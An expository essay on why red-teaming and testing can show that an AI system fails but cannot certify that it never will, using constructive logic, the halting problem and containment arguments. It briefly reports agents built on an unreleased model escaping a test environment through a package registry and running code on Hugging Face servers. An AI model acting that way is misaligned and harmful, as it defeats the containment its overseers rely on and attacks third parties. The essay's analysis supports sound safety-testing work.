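# Why red-teaming can show that a model fails but not that it cannot: safety tests and the limited principle of omniscience

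## Failures that can be exhibited and safety claims that must be proved

Red-teaming is the practice of searching for inputs that make a system behave harmfully. The name comes from military war games, in which American planners set a "red team" playing the enemy against a "blue team". It reached artificial intelligence (AI) through computer security, where red-teamers imitate an attacker and try to break into a particular network. In AI the target is usually a language model, a program that answers text with text. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, testers usually learn what the model is not supposed to do, then write prompt after prompt, changing tactics as they go, to make it do that. A company may test whether its product will give out banned content, while a national security agency is more likely to test whether the model would help somebody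 build a chemical or biological weapon.

A red-teaming exercise can end in two ways. If a tester finds a prompt to which the model replies with working instructions for a nerve agent, that shows the model can fail. Anyone can look at the prompt and the reply, and a chemist can check the recipe. If the testers find nothing after some weeks, the model may be safe, or they may have missed a prompt that would have worked. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and its results are "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". People nevertheless tend to take a plan to red-team a model for safety as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

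A witness is enough to establish that some input causes harm. It consists of a specific input and the run it produces, which together show a failure that people can check in finite time. "No input causes harm" is a universal safety claim, which covers every input in some stated set, including those nobody has thought of. Establishing it requires a certificate, a finite and checkable piece of evidence such as a proof that no input in the set causes a failure. A certificate can be simple. For a thermostat with forty settings, a table of forty correct readings is enough. A clean record, meaning a finite run of tests that found no failure, is a certificate only if somebody also knows that the tests covered every input in the set.

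### Dijkstra's multiplier

Programmers met this problem long before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered how to check that the circuitry of a machine at his university correctly multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. The number of possible multiplications is finite, 2⁵⁴ or about 18 quadrillion, but testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds each.

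So the machine would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its working life. Its users still wanted every one of them to be right, because nobody knew in advance which few they would ask for. The same is true of a chatbot and its prompts. As long as engineers treat the machine as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, they can only test a sample, and a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. At the end of the section, Dijkstra drew the now-famous corollary that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!"

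People usually quote that line by itself, and by itself it is too strong. The multiplier had finitely many inputs, but testing them all would have taken too long. A smaller multiplier could have been tested completely. The programmer Hillel Wayne makes this objection in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Tests can also complete a proof. Once we have shown that the program treats all inputs within each class alike, we only need to test one input from each class.

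Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing does not show the absence of bugs is best read as applying to a black box with more inputs than anyone can try. Dijkstra would probably have agreed, since his own remedy was to stop treating the machine as a black box. His *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) explains how knowledge of a program's internal structure lets one argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. This reasoning replaces the tests that nobody has time to run.

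The 1970 text also criticizes programmers who excuse a program's failure as only a very special case, when mathematicians accept that one counterexample refutes a conjecture. The excuse is sometimes reasonable. A developer may be content with a model that gives harmful answers once in ten million conversations, and one harmful answer does not refute a claim that the model meets that standard. But this is a claim about the harm rate, the probability of a harmful output. The developer has given up the universal safety claim, which a single harmful answer refutes, however special the case.

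Testing still has an advantage over proof. Wayne ran a small example through Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The prover caught a real error, an attempt to read the item before the start of a list. Once that was fixed, it reported a second error that could occur only if the list were empty. The list could not be empty at that point, but the prover could not prove this. A failed test, by contrast, points to something that happened. Wayne concludes that a little testing may well find a real bug, whereas a little verification gains almost nothing. This seems a fair account of why red-teaming came first in AI as well.

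### Ten thousand passes

A small piece of notation makes the gap between a clean record and a certificate exact. Suppose that someone can put all the inputs in a numbered list. With text this is easy: take the shortest strings first, and sort strings of the same length alphabetically. Run the system on input number n, and write aₙ = 0 if it passes and aₙ = 1 if it fails. The system's whole behaviour, as far as safety goes, is now an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s:

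a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, …

The universal safety claim becomes "aₙ = 0 for all n". Its opposite becomes "aₙ = 1 for some n", and a witness to it is a particular n together with the run that produced the 1.

A red team might try the first 10,000 inputs and record 10,000 zeros. Those results fit a system that has a 0 at every place forever, but they also fit a system that has a 0 at every place except number 10,001, where it has a 1. Any verdict based only on those results must be the same for both systems, so it is wrong about one of them. One more test would catch the second system, but not a third whose only failure is at place 10,002. Testing places out of order doesn't solve the problem either. Clever testers will catch failures that others miss, but any finite number of tests leaves places untried, and a system might fail at exactly one of those.

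A 1 behaves quite differently. If a₄₁₇ = 1, the system fails on input 417, and no later result can take that back.

Telling the first two systems apart without running test 10,001 requires knowing more than the test results, such as the program's code or a proof that the system handles every long input the way it handles some short one. A statistical assumption about how the testers drew their inputs would support a conclusion about harm rates, but not the conclusion that every place holds a 0.

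### What it takes to assert an "or"

In ordinary logic, we can assert that a system either has a failure somewhere or has none, even if nobody has tested it. Constructive mathematics allows this assertion only if we can produce a failure or prove that there is none, which is close to what a safety engineer would want.

In constructive mathematics "there exists" means "we can construct". The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer began to develop it systematically in his doctoral thesis of 1907. The American Errett Bishop showed in 1967 that one could rebuild a large part of mathematical analysis in this way. It rests on a reading of the logical words that bears the initials of Brouwer, Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* (1997) gives it in this form:

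- To prove "P or Q", one must have a proof of P or a proof of Q.
- To prove "there exists an x with property P", one must construct an x and prove that it has the property.
- A proof of "every x in the set S has property P" is an algorithm that, applied to any x and to the data showing that x belongs to S, proves that x has the property.
- To prove "not P", one must show that P leads to a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.
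- A proof of "if P, then Q" is an algorithm that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

The first line carries most of the weight here. Whoever asserts an "or" must be able to say which side holds.

A standard example of what the rule excludes is a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a to the power b is rational. An irrational number, such as √2, is one that is not a fraction of whole numbers. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, then a = b = √2 is such a pair. If it is irrational, then that number can be a and √2 can be b, because raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2. The argument gives two candidate pairs but does not show which one works. A constructive mathematician does not accept this as a proof of existence, which would require a specific pair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* supplies one, a = √2 and b =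 log₂ 9, for which a to the power b is 3.

The same reading applies to the sequence of test results. "Some input fails" means that someone can produce a witness. "No input fails" means that someone has a method that proves, for any given input, that it passes. A finite description of such a method is a certificate. "Either no input fails or some input does" means that someone already has a certificate or a witness. A red team that has only 10,000 zeros has neither, so it may not assert that either/or statement.

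This is stricter than ordinary speech. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, constructive mathematicians object to the law of excluded middle ("P or not P", for every statement P) because no general method settles every statement. They do not claim that the law is false. Many particular statements can be settled by a method, and mathematicians call those decidable. For example, whether a system fails on at least one of forty given inputs can be decided by running the forty tests, provided each test ends with a verdict.

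### Four principles

Constructive mathematicians also study what would follow if they accepted several fragments of the law of excluded middle. Four of these fragments closely match questions about testing. Hannes Diener's *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2020), a survey of which theorems depend on which fragments, states all four. In each, (aₙ) is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and "or" and "there exists" have their constructive meanings.

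The **limited principle of omniscience (LPO)** is the statement that, for every sequence (aₙ), either aₙ = 0 for all n or there exists an n with aₙ = 1. Applied to testing, it is the claim that, given any system and any list of inputs, one can either certify that the system fails on none of them or produce an input on which it fails.

The **weak limited principle of omniscience (WLPO)** is the claim that for every sequence (aₙ), either aₙ = 0 for all n, or it is not the case that aₙ = 0 for all n. Applied to testing, this means a tester can either prove that no input fails or prove that the system cannot pass every input, but the second proof need not provide a failing input.

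The **lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO)** is the statement that, for every binary sequence (aₙ) with at most one 1, either aₙ = 0 for all even n or aₙ = 0 for all odd n. In testing, this means that if a system fails on at most one input in the list, one can name either the even-numbered inputs or the odd-numbered inputs as free of failures.

**Markov's principle** is the statement that, for every sequence (aₙ) of 0s and 1s, if it is contradictory that aₙ = 0 for all n, then there is an n with aₙ = 1. Applied to testing, this means that if someone has proved that the system cannot pass every test, running the tests in order will eventually turn up a failure.

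In ordinary logic the second half of LPO and the second half of WLPO are equivalent, but constructively they are not. If a proof derived a contradiction from the assumption that a certain model refuses every dangerous request, the model's developer would learn that it is unsafe but would have no prompt to examine, nothing to patch, and nothing to show a sceptical manager. The mathematician Hermann Weyl, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked that such existence proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

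Markov's principle bridges that gap with a brute-force search, which tests input 1, then input 2, and so on, and relies on the contradiction to guarantee that it ends. The principle gives no bound on how long the search will take, which could be longer than the universe lasts. This is one reason most constructive mathematicians are suspicious of it. The Russian school founded by A. A. Markov accepted it, though no constructive school accepts LPO. There is a practical case for accepting Markov's principle, since anyone can write the program that carries out the search.

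LPO is equivalent to WLPO and Markov's principle together. Diener uses this equivalence in another proof.

Suppose first that LPO holds. Then every sequence either is all 0s or has a place n with aₙ = 1. In the second case, "all 0s" is contradictory, so WLPO holds. Markov's principle also holds, because if "all 0s" is contradictory for a sequence, the first case is impossible and the sequence must have a place with a 1.

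WLPO and Markov's principle together imply LPO. For any sequence of 0s and 1s, WLPO gives either a proof that all the terms are 0 or a proof that this is impossible. In the first case, LPO already holds for the sequence. In the second, Markov's principle gives a 1 in the sequence, so LPO holds again.

In terms of testing, LPO decides whether a system is safe and, if it is unsafe, provides an input that makes it fail. Once the system is known to be unsafe, a machine can find such an input by running tests until one fails, however long that takes. The difficulty is in deciding whether the system is safe, because a verdict of "safe" has to cover infinitely many tests.

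LLPO is weaker than WLPO, which implies it. Given a sequence with at most one 1, we can apply WLPO to the terms at even places. Either they are all 0 or it is impossible that they are all 0. In the first case, we choose the even half as the one that is all 0. In the second, we choose the odd half, because a 1 at an odd place would be the only 1 in the sequence, which would make the even places all 0, contrary to assumption. Even so, no algorithm can make the choice LLPO requires in general, as the case of two safeguards will show.

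LPO also applies to real numbers. A system's test results can be written as the digits of a binary number, x = 0.a₁a₂a₃…, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, so that a failure on the first test adds 1/2 to x, a failure on the second adds 1/4, and so on. If every test passes, x is 0. If someone can show that x is greater than 1/2ᴺ for some particular N, then there is a failure among the first N results, because all the later results together cannot add up to more than 1/2ᴺ. A general method for deciding whether a real number is zero or measurably different from zero would therefore settle whether any such sequence contains a failure. Diener lists the corresponding statement, that every real number is negative, zero or positive, as equivalent to LPO. Restating a safety claim as a probability therefore doesn't always avoid the problem. Although it may be a modest claim that the harm rate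 is below one in a million, the claim that it is exactly zero can be as hard to settle as the universal safety claim.

### A definite fact without a general method

The word "omniscience" is Bishop's. According to nLab, an online reference work on mathematics, the name reflects the fact that anyone using such a principle in actual computation would have to know something they cannot compute. Using the full law of excluded middle in every situation would require knowing everything. LPO is "limited" because it applies only to infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so anyone who could survey a whole infinite sequence at once could use it.

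In classical logic, the logic of most mathematics and of daily life, LPO is true. Either every term of the sequence is 0 or not every term is, and if not, some term is 1. The constructive objection to LPO does not imply a third possibility. A fixed program with definite outputs either has a failing input or has none, even if no one ever finds out which.

Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates this, and Diener reports that Brouwer's tradition used it for this purpose. Suppose we list all the ways of choosing positive whole numbers x, y, z and a whole-number exponent k greater than 2, writing 1 where xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ and 0 elsewhere. For more than three centuries, every entry anyone had checked was 0, but nobody knew whether a 1 appeared later. In 1995 Andrew Wiles proved that there is none. The sequence had been all 0s the whole time, but only the proof entitled people to say so, however many entries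 they had already checked.

LPO requires a method that works for every sequence, so a certificate for one sequence is not enough. The function that assigns 0 to every sequence that is all 0s, and 1 to every other sequence, is well defined classically. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, even in classical reasoning, it is provably false that a computer program exists that calculates this function for every computable sequence. The later example of a program tied to Goldbach's conjecture shows why. By analogy, AI safety testing lacks a general method for finding out whether a system can fail. This does not mean that every system has a hidden failure, or that nobody can ever prove a particular system safe.

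### Three assumptions

Translating safety testing into sequences of 0s and 1s depends on three assumptions that real systems often break. The eight cases below test those assumptions.

*The inputs can be listed.* This is true of text prompts, and of recordings and images once a computer has stored them as digits. But any real model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so its list is finite. LPO poses no difficulty for a finite list, because one could in principle try every entry, although in practice there are too many, as with Dijkstra's multiplier. Other systems take quantities such as distance and speed as input, and mathematicians describe these with real numbers, which no list can exhaust. This need not be worse for the tester than an infinite list, because nearby values often lead to similar behaviour, and a proof can then cover a whole region of inputs in one step.

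To record each verdict as a definite 0 or 1, testers need a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a failure. CSET's workshop on AI testing in December 2024 found considerable confusion about this, including about what it means to "break" a model. A certificate also depends on the specification. As Wayne stresses, a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Even with a perfect specification, the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next, because most language models choose their words partly at random. The verdict for such a prompt is more naturally recorded as a probability of failure, which a single run does not reveal.

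*The system stays the same.* All the 0s and 1s must belong to one system, but developers retrain their models and adjust the filters around them, and CSET notes that red-teaming results may then change. A witness against last month's version, or a certificate for it, still holds for that version but may not hold for the new one. Brouwer had considered sequences of this kind. Most mathematicians take a sequence to follow a rule that fixes every term in advance, but Brouwer also admitted sequences whose terms a person chooses one at a time. The person might write a hundred 0s and then choose a 1. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brouwer found LPO unacceptable because such sequences are possible. While someone is still free to insert a 1, no study of the terms so far can rule one out.

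## A program that misbehaves only if Goldbach's conjecture is false

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A programmer can turn it into a safety question by writing a program that goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and looks for two primes that add up to each. If the program ever reaches an even number with no such pair, it deletes all the user's files. Pérez-Acle (2026) uses a program of this kind in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, but there the forbidden act is opening a safe.

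Each check takes a finite time, because the program only has to try the primes smaller than the number in question. So the test sequence is easy to write down. Let aₙ = 0 if 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes, and aₙ = 1 if it is not:

- a₁ = 0, because 4 = 2 + 2
- a₂ = 0, because 6 = 3 + 3
- a₃ = 0, because 8 = 3 + 5
- a₄ = 0, because 10 = 3 + 7

The safety claim, that aₙ = 0 for every n, is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture. A 1 anywhere in the sequence would refute both, and anyone could confirm that 1 by trying the primes again.

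The conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so roughly the first two quintillion terms are 0. No red team will ever run that many tests without a failure. Dijkstra's multiplier was a black box to its testers, but this program would fit on a page, and a reader can understand every line and see exactly what the safety question is without learning the answer.

Pérez-Acle described the conjecture as open in November 2026. The date matters because *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One recent result is a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply this statement.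 The statement doesn't imply Goldbach's conjecture, because numbers that aren't prime, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, also qualify. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved the weaker statement for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming another unproved hypothesis. According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then proved it for every even number greater than 2 without assuming that hypothesis, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a system that verifies proofs by machine.

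A second program could be written to delete files only if this weaker statement is false. Until 2026, the only evidence that either program was safe was its clean test record. Now only the second has a certificate of safety, although no test has ever distinguished the two.

A certificate that the Goldbach program never misbehaves would have to prove a correct statement of the conjecture. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version in Lean. It replaced exact equality with a subtraction that cannot go below zero, so the primes 3 and 3 passed as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six of Karazoupis's proof checks accepted the result. A separate audit covered 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equals only one of them, 6.

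### From one conjecture to every program

Anyone who had a general method for telling safe programs from unsafe ones could use it to settle Goldbach's conjecture. So, as long as the conjecture is open, nobody has such a method in working order. But this argument expires on the day that somebody settles the conjecture by other means. A permanent one starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936 in a slightly different form. The problem is to find out, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. No program can do this in every case:

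1. Suppose that a program D can. It always stops, and its answer is always right.
2. Write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses D to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If D answers yes, G loops forever. If D answers no, G stops.
3. Run G on its own text. If D answers that G stops, G loops forever. If D answers that it does not, G stops. D is wrong in both cases, so there is no such D.

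The result carries over to safety by a reduction, which here means a mechanical way to turn any halting question into a safety question with the same answer:

1. Suppose that a program S sorts every program correctly into safe and unsafe, and always stops.
2. Take any machine M and any input x. Write a program P with these instructions: run M on x in a simulation, where nothing M does can reach the outside world, and if the simulation ends, delete the user's files. Writing P takes no knowledge of whether M stops.
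3. If M stops on x, P goes on to delete the files, so it is unsafe. If M never stops, P never gets that far, so it is safe.
4. S's verdict on P would therefore settle whether M stops on x. Since this would work for every M and x, S would solve the halting problem. There is no such S.

Pérez-Acle takes this construction from Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove the same result and spell out what it needs. At least one program must be able to break the rule, and running a simulation first must neither break the rule nor prevent a later breach. (The labels in their title are logicians' shorthand. A Π1 statement is a claim that every number passes some finite check, and a Σ1 statement is a claim that at least one does.)

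Unsafe programs are easier to recognise than safe ones. A set of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and never accepts any other, though it may run forever on programs outside the set. The set of unsafe programs is confirmable, since one can run a program and wait for the files to disappear. The set of safe programs is not confirmable. If it were, one could alternate between the two procedures on any program until one of them accepted it, and this would sort safe programs from unsafe ones, which no procedure can do.

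So every certificate system that never certifies an unsafe program also misses some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one of these safe programs. Suppose that a checker examines proposed certificates, always stops, and never accepts one for an unsafe program. Let q be a program that goes through every possible certificate, runs the checker on each to see whether it certifies q itself, and deletes the files if one passes. (A standard construction allows a program to refer to its own text.) If a certificate passed, q would delete the files, and the checker would have accepted a certificate for an unsafe program. So none passes, and q searches forever. It is safe, but the checker accepts no certificate for it. Such a program can be short. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the rest of the program took fewer than 950 characters each time.

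The same argument shows why LPO fails when "or" has to be a choice that a computer program can make. For a machine M and an input x, let hₙ = 1 if M stops at exactly step n, and hₙ = 0 otherwise. A computer can work out any term by running M for n steps. Under this reading, LPO requires a program that takes the rule for any such sequence and either reports that all its terms are 0 or returns the position of a 1. Applied to h, that program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so LPO is false and not merely unproved. WLPO is false too, because a program that only answered whether all the terms are 0 would also solve the halting problem. Markov's principle still holds, because if it is contradictory that M runs forever, a program can run M until it stops.

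### What a better attacker changes

An AI system trained on every known attack could try far more prompts than the few thousand a human red team tries, and could choose them better. Kang and Kim prove that even if such a system found no failures, this would not show that the model cannot fail.

Kang and Kim start from two events. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, running code on dozens of its servers. In October, OpenAI published more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Kang and Kim describe both as the same loop, in which a statistical model (the "proposer") suggests candidates and a mechanical check (the "verifier") accepts or rejects each one. For an attack, a candidate is an input and a number of steps, and the verifier runs the target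 for that many steps to see whether it breaks the rule.

If the loop has a budget, which may differ from one target to the next, it answers "unsafe" at the first candidate that works and "no violation found" when the budget runs out. The answer "unsafe" is always right, because the loop has found a witness. The other answer is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong for only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and have the loop check each target against the table first. The loop would then sort every program correctly, which the halting argument rules out.

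This proof assumes only that the proposer is a program that always delivers its next candidate, so it applies equally to a system that tries all inputs in alphabetical order and to the best attacker anyone could train. A better proposer changes the order of the search, so it finds more failures within a given budget and finds them sooner, which may be very useful. Without a budget, a proposer that eventually tries everything will find a failure in every unsafe program. On a safe program, the loop never ends, and the run of failed attacks always looks the same as one that is about to succeed.

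A language model usually picks its words partly at random, which the proof does not directly cover. But randomness does not get around the proof. Pérez-Acle shows that any randomised method that gave the right verdict on every program with a probability of at least two thirds could be converted into a non-random method that was always right.

Kang and Kim's result concerns conclusive answers. It doesn't establish how often the loop is wrong, since the loop could be wrong about infinitely many programs that nobody would ever write. They also define assurance as having a derivation of the safety claim, which does not come in degrees. By that standard, a system that experts have attacked for a year has no more assurance on the next input than one they have attacked for an afternoon. This is logically right, but it is not much help to somebody who has to choose which of the two to release.

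### Failures that leave no witness

So far, failure has been easier to prove than compliance, because one bad run is enough. This holds for prohibitions, rules that a program must never do a certain thing. Pérez-Acle proves that for other ordinary rules, neither failure nor compliance can be confirmed.

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
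| Confidentiality: publish the same values whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

In the confidentiality case, the program receives a secret, which is either 0 or 1. An observer sees the values it publishes, in order, but cannot see how long they take or whether a run with no further output has ended. Suppose the program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first simulates a machine M and publishes a 0 only if M stops. If M runs forever, the two outputs never match, and the program has leaked the secret. But a tester who compares the runs sees a 0 in one output and nothing yet in the other, and cannot tell whether this is a leak or a delay. Compliance is no easier to confirm. Another program might simulate M in both cases and publish the secret itself if M stops, so that it complies only if M never stops.

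For the response rule, take a program that accepts any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1, when it prints "done". The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number gets to 1, so the program keeps the response rule exactly if that conjecture is true. If some number climbs forever, a tester who enters it will see a program still at work, as with a number that merely takes a long time. No tester can work through all the starting numbers either. (Pérez-Acle suggests that the Collatz conjecture could also replace Goldbach's in the earlier example. As the conjecture is usually stated, this seems to be a slip. A program can recognise an even number that is not the sum of two primes, but it has no general way to recognise a number that never reaches 1, so there would be no moment for it to misbehave.)

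Red-teaming can sometimes prove that a program breaks rules like these, but there is no guarantee that every violation will leave conclusive evidence. If one run publishes a 3 where the other publishes a 5, the tester has proof of a leak. If the code is a bare endless loop, reading it proves that the program will never answer. The result on confidentiality also depends on what the observer can see, and in practice an attacker may well be able to time the program.

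Pérez-Acle traces all of these results to one condition. A property of a program's visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a finite record of events can establish it, whatever the program does later, and a machine can list the records that do. "Has deleted the files" meets this condition, but "will answer everybody" does not. People who write specifications can use this to choose requirements that are easier to test. If they require a program to answer every request within ten seconds, a tester can record a failure when the time runs out instead of waiting forever, although checking against a time limit can take a lot of computation. If they require the program to sign a log entry before acting, compliance becomes confirmable because the entry is a finite record. Violations are then harder to confirm, since a program that has done nothing yet may still be about to sign.

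### 2.2 million random programs

These proofs all rely on programs built to cause trouble. To find out how often ordinary programs do, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs ran on a simple simulated machine that stores whole numbers in a few registers and can add or subtract 1, jump to another instruction, publish a value or perform the forbidden action. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden action by then.

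Judging the test required knowing the right answers. Pérez-Acle counted a program as settled only if it stopped, returned to an earlier state (and so would repeat forever), met a proven condition for being stuck in a cycle, or could be decided from its text, for instance because it contained no forbidden instruction. The error rates exclude all other programs.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and at every program length the median first violation came between the second and sixth steps. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24, the greatest length. For these longest programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical".

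That conclusion is reasonable for random programs, but the zero may be too low. A program that first misbehaved after the runs used to settle the answers had ended would count as unsettled and drop out of the error rate. Including such programs would have made the long tests look worse. Pérez-Acle also says that the figures do not estimate how deployed AI agents behave. Nobody, including an attacker, builds an agent by drawing instructions at random.

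Lengthening the confidentiality test beyond 64 steps did not reduce the share of compliant programs it wrongly rejected, which stayed between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on program length. The test wrongly rejected 5,433 programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless, repeating sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test cut off the two runs. The test made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs for which both runs stopped within the limit.

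Pérez-Acle also ran the Goldbach program. It passed the test at every limit from 10 steps to a million, and by the millionth step it had checked the even numbers up to 2,000,004. A program tied instead to the false conjecture that every square is below one million was caught at step 1,001.

### One program and all programs

The halting argument rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on every program, but not a method that gives the right verdict on a particular one. For the Goldbach program, either a one-line program that prints "safe" or one that prints "unsafe" is correct. The safety of the Goldbach program is therefore trivially decidable, in the technical sense. The same is true of any fixed program with a fixed specification, including a particular language model.

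This shows that undecidability is not what keeps people from knowing whether the Goldbach program is safe. They lack a certificate or a witness for this one case, and either may turn up. Until then, they still can't tell which of the two lines to believe, and a constructive mathematician would refuse to assert that the program is either safe or unsafe. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, has a long-known equivalent form that a program can test one whole number at a time, so someone could have written a file-deleting program for it too. Such a program now has a certificate, a Lean proof of about 17 million lines that was found with Anthropic's model Claude and announced by Levent Alpöge on 20 November 2026. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a full check, which included a second, independently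 written proof checker, finished without errors.

Kang and Kim point out that in any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, some true safety statements have no proof. The program q shows that this obstacle is limited. Its checker cannot accept any certificate for q, but the argument above proved q safe on the assumption that the checker makes no mistakes. Someone who trusts the checker can add that assumption to it and certify q, though the enlarged checker will then miss some other safe program. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, a counterexample would refute it by plain arithmetic. So a proof that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture would also show that it is true and that the file-deleting program is safe.

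Given this distinction, the broad claims of 2026 that nobody can verify the safety of AI look weaker. Pérez-Acle's title is accurate, since no finite rulebook can certify *every* safe program. But the abstract's stronger claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good" is false if taken literally, because a program with no forbidden instruction is safe, and anyone can see this by reading it. In a separate experiment on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle's own methods certified 98.2% for safety and were never wrong.

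Kang and Kim are more careful on this point. They call it a misreading to conclude from undecidability that no particular program has a safety proof, and they recommend building systems that contain agents so that such a proof exists before deployment. Their treatment of real computers is more open to dispute. They acknowledge that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite, but reply that the number of possible states is so vast that to a defender it might as well be infinite. This is the same serious difficulty as with Dijkstra's multiplier, but it is a judgement about what is practical, not an impossibility theorem. Undecidability also did not cause the July breach. The agents got out through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and by Kang and Kim's own account, a valid safety proof that treated the registry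 as only a channel for fetching packages would not have stopped them.

A language model that performs a fixed number of operations for each word and stops at a maximum length always finishes. It cannot contain an arbitrary endless computation, so the reduction from the halting problem fails. The theorem is more relevant to Pérez-Acle's original setting, in which an AI assistant writes new programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper needs a method that works for programs it has never seen, some of which may come from an adversary who has studied the method.

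Even that gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. It can admit the programs that users need and nothing harmful, and reject the rest, including some that are safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extension programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, works this way. The drawback is that this approach rejects some useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs get through under a very crude rule, which admits only programs that contain no forbidden instruction anywhere, by applying it to every possible machine with three, four and five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

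## Two safeguards, at most one of which ever fails

LLPO is the claim that one can always pick a safe program from a pair when at least one of the two is guaranteed to be safe. This looks easier than judging a single program with no such guarantee, but an invented case shows why no algorithm can always do it.

Suppose a company protects a chatbot with two filters. Filter A screens users' requests, and filter B screens the chatbot's replies. Engineers test them in turn, starting with A, and never stop. They write 0 when a filter blocks a harmful text and 1 when it lets one through. The first 1 trips a lock, and from then on both filters block everything. The whole record therefore contains at most one 1, with A's results in the odd places and B's in the even places:

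- A: a₁, a₃, a₅, …
- B: a₂, a₄, a₆, …

Since there can be at most one failure, at least one filter never fails. LLPO adds that somebody can name a filter that never fails. This requirement is lenient because either answer is right if neither filter ever fails. The only wrong answer is the filter with the single failure, if there is one.

The same holds without the lock. Diener gives an equivalent form of LLPO in which each filter may fail many times: if A and B do not both fail, then A never fails or B never fails. Recording only the first failure gives a record with at most one 1, as before. The step from "not both" to "not this one or not that one" is one of De Morgan's laws, which most people use without noticing.

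### A machine that waits for the choice

Someone who sees only the test results has to choose between A and B after finitely many of them. If the first 1,000 are all 0, A may still fail at place 1,001 or B at place 1,002, so either choice could be wrong. *Weihrauch degrees without roots* (Uftring, 2023) makes this precise with a sequence of records that each contain a single 1, one place later than in the previous record. These records agree with the all-0 record for longer and longer, but the right answer keeps switching between A and B.

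Reading the code of the filters does not help in general either:

1. Suppose that a program C can always choose. Given the text of any program that prints a record with at most one 1, C stops and names a filter that never fails.
2. Write a program G that prints results in pairs, one for A and one for B. Before it prints pair number k, G runs C on G's own text for k steps.
3. As long as C has not answered, G prints 0 for both filters.
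4. At the first pair for which C has answered, G prints 1 for the filter that C named and 0 for the other. After that it prints only 0s.

G prints at most one 1 whatever C does, so C has to give an answer for it. If C takes 5,000 steps to name A, for example, both filters pass their first 4,999 tests and A fails its 5,000th. C's answer is therefore wrong, so no such C exists.

A chooser could avoid this mistake by never answering. In that case, G prints 0s forever and neither filter ever fails, so either name would have been right. Any chooser that makes no mistakes must therefore run forever on some pair of filters that never fail.

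The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version uses a single list of machines, fixed in advance, that defeats every chooser. All possible programs are numbered, and machine m runs program m on the number m. If the program outputs one of the two halves, machine m puts its only 1 in that half. Any program that tries to name a clean half for every machine is therefore wrong about the machine that shares its number.

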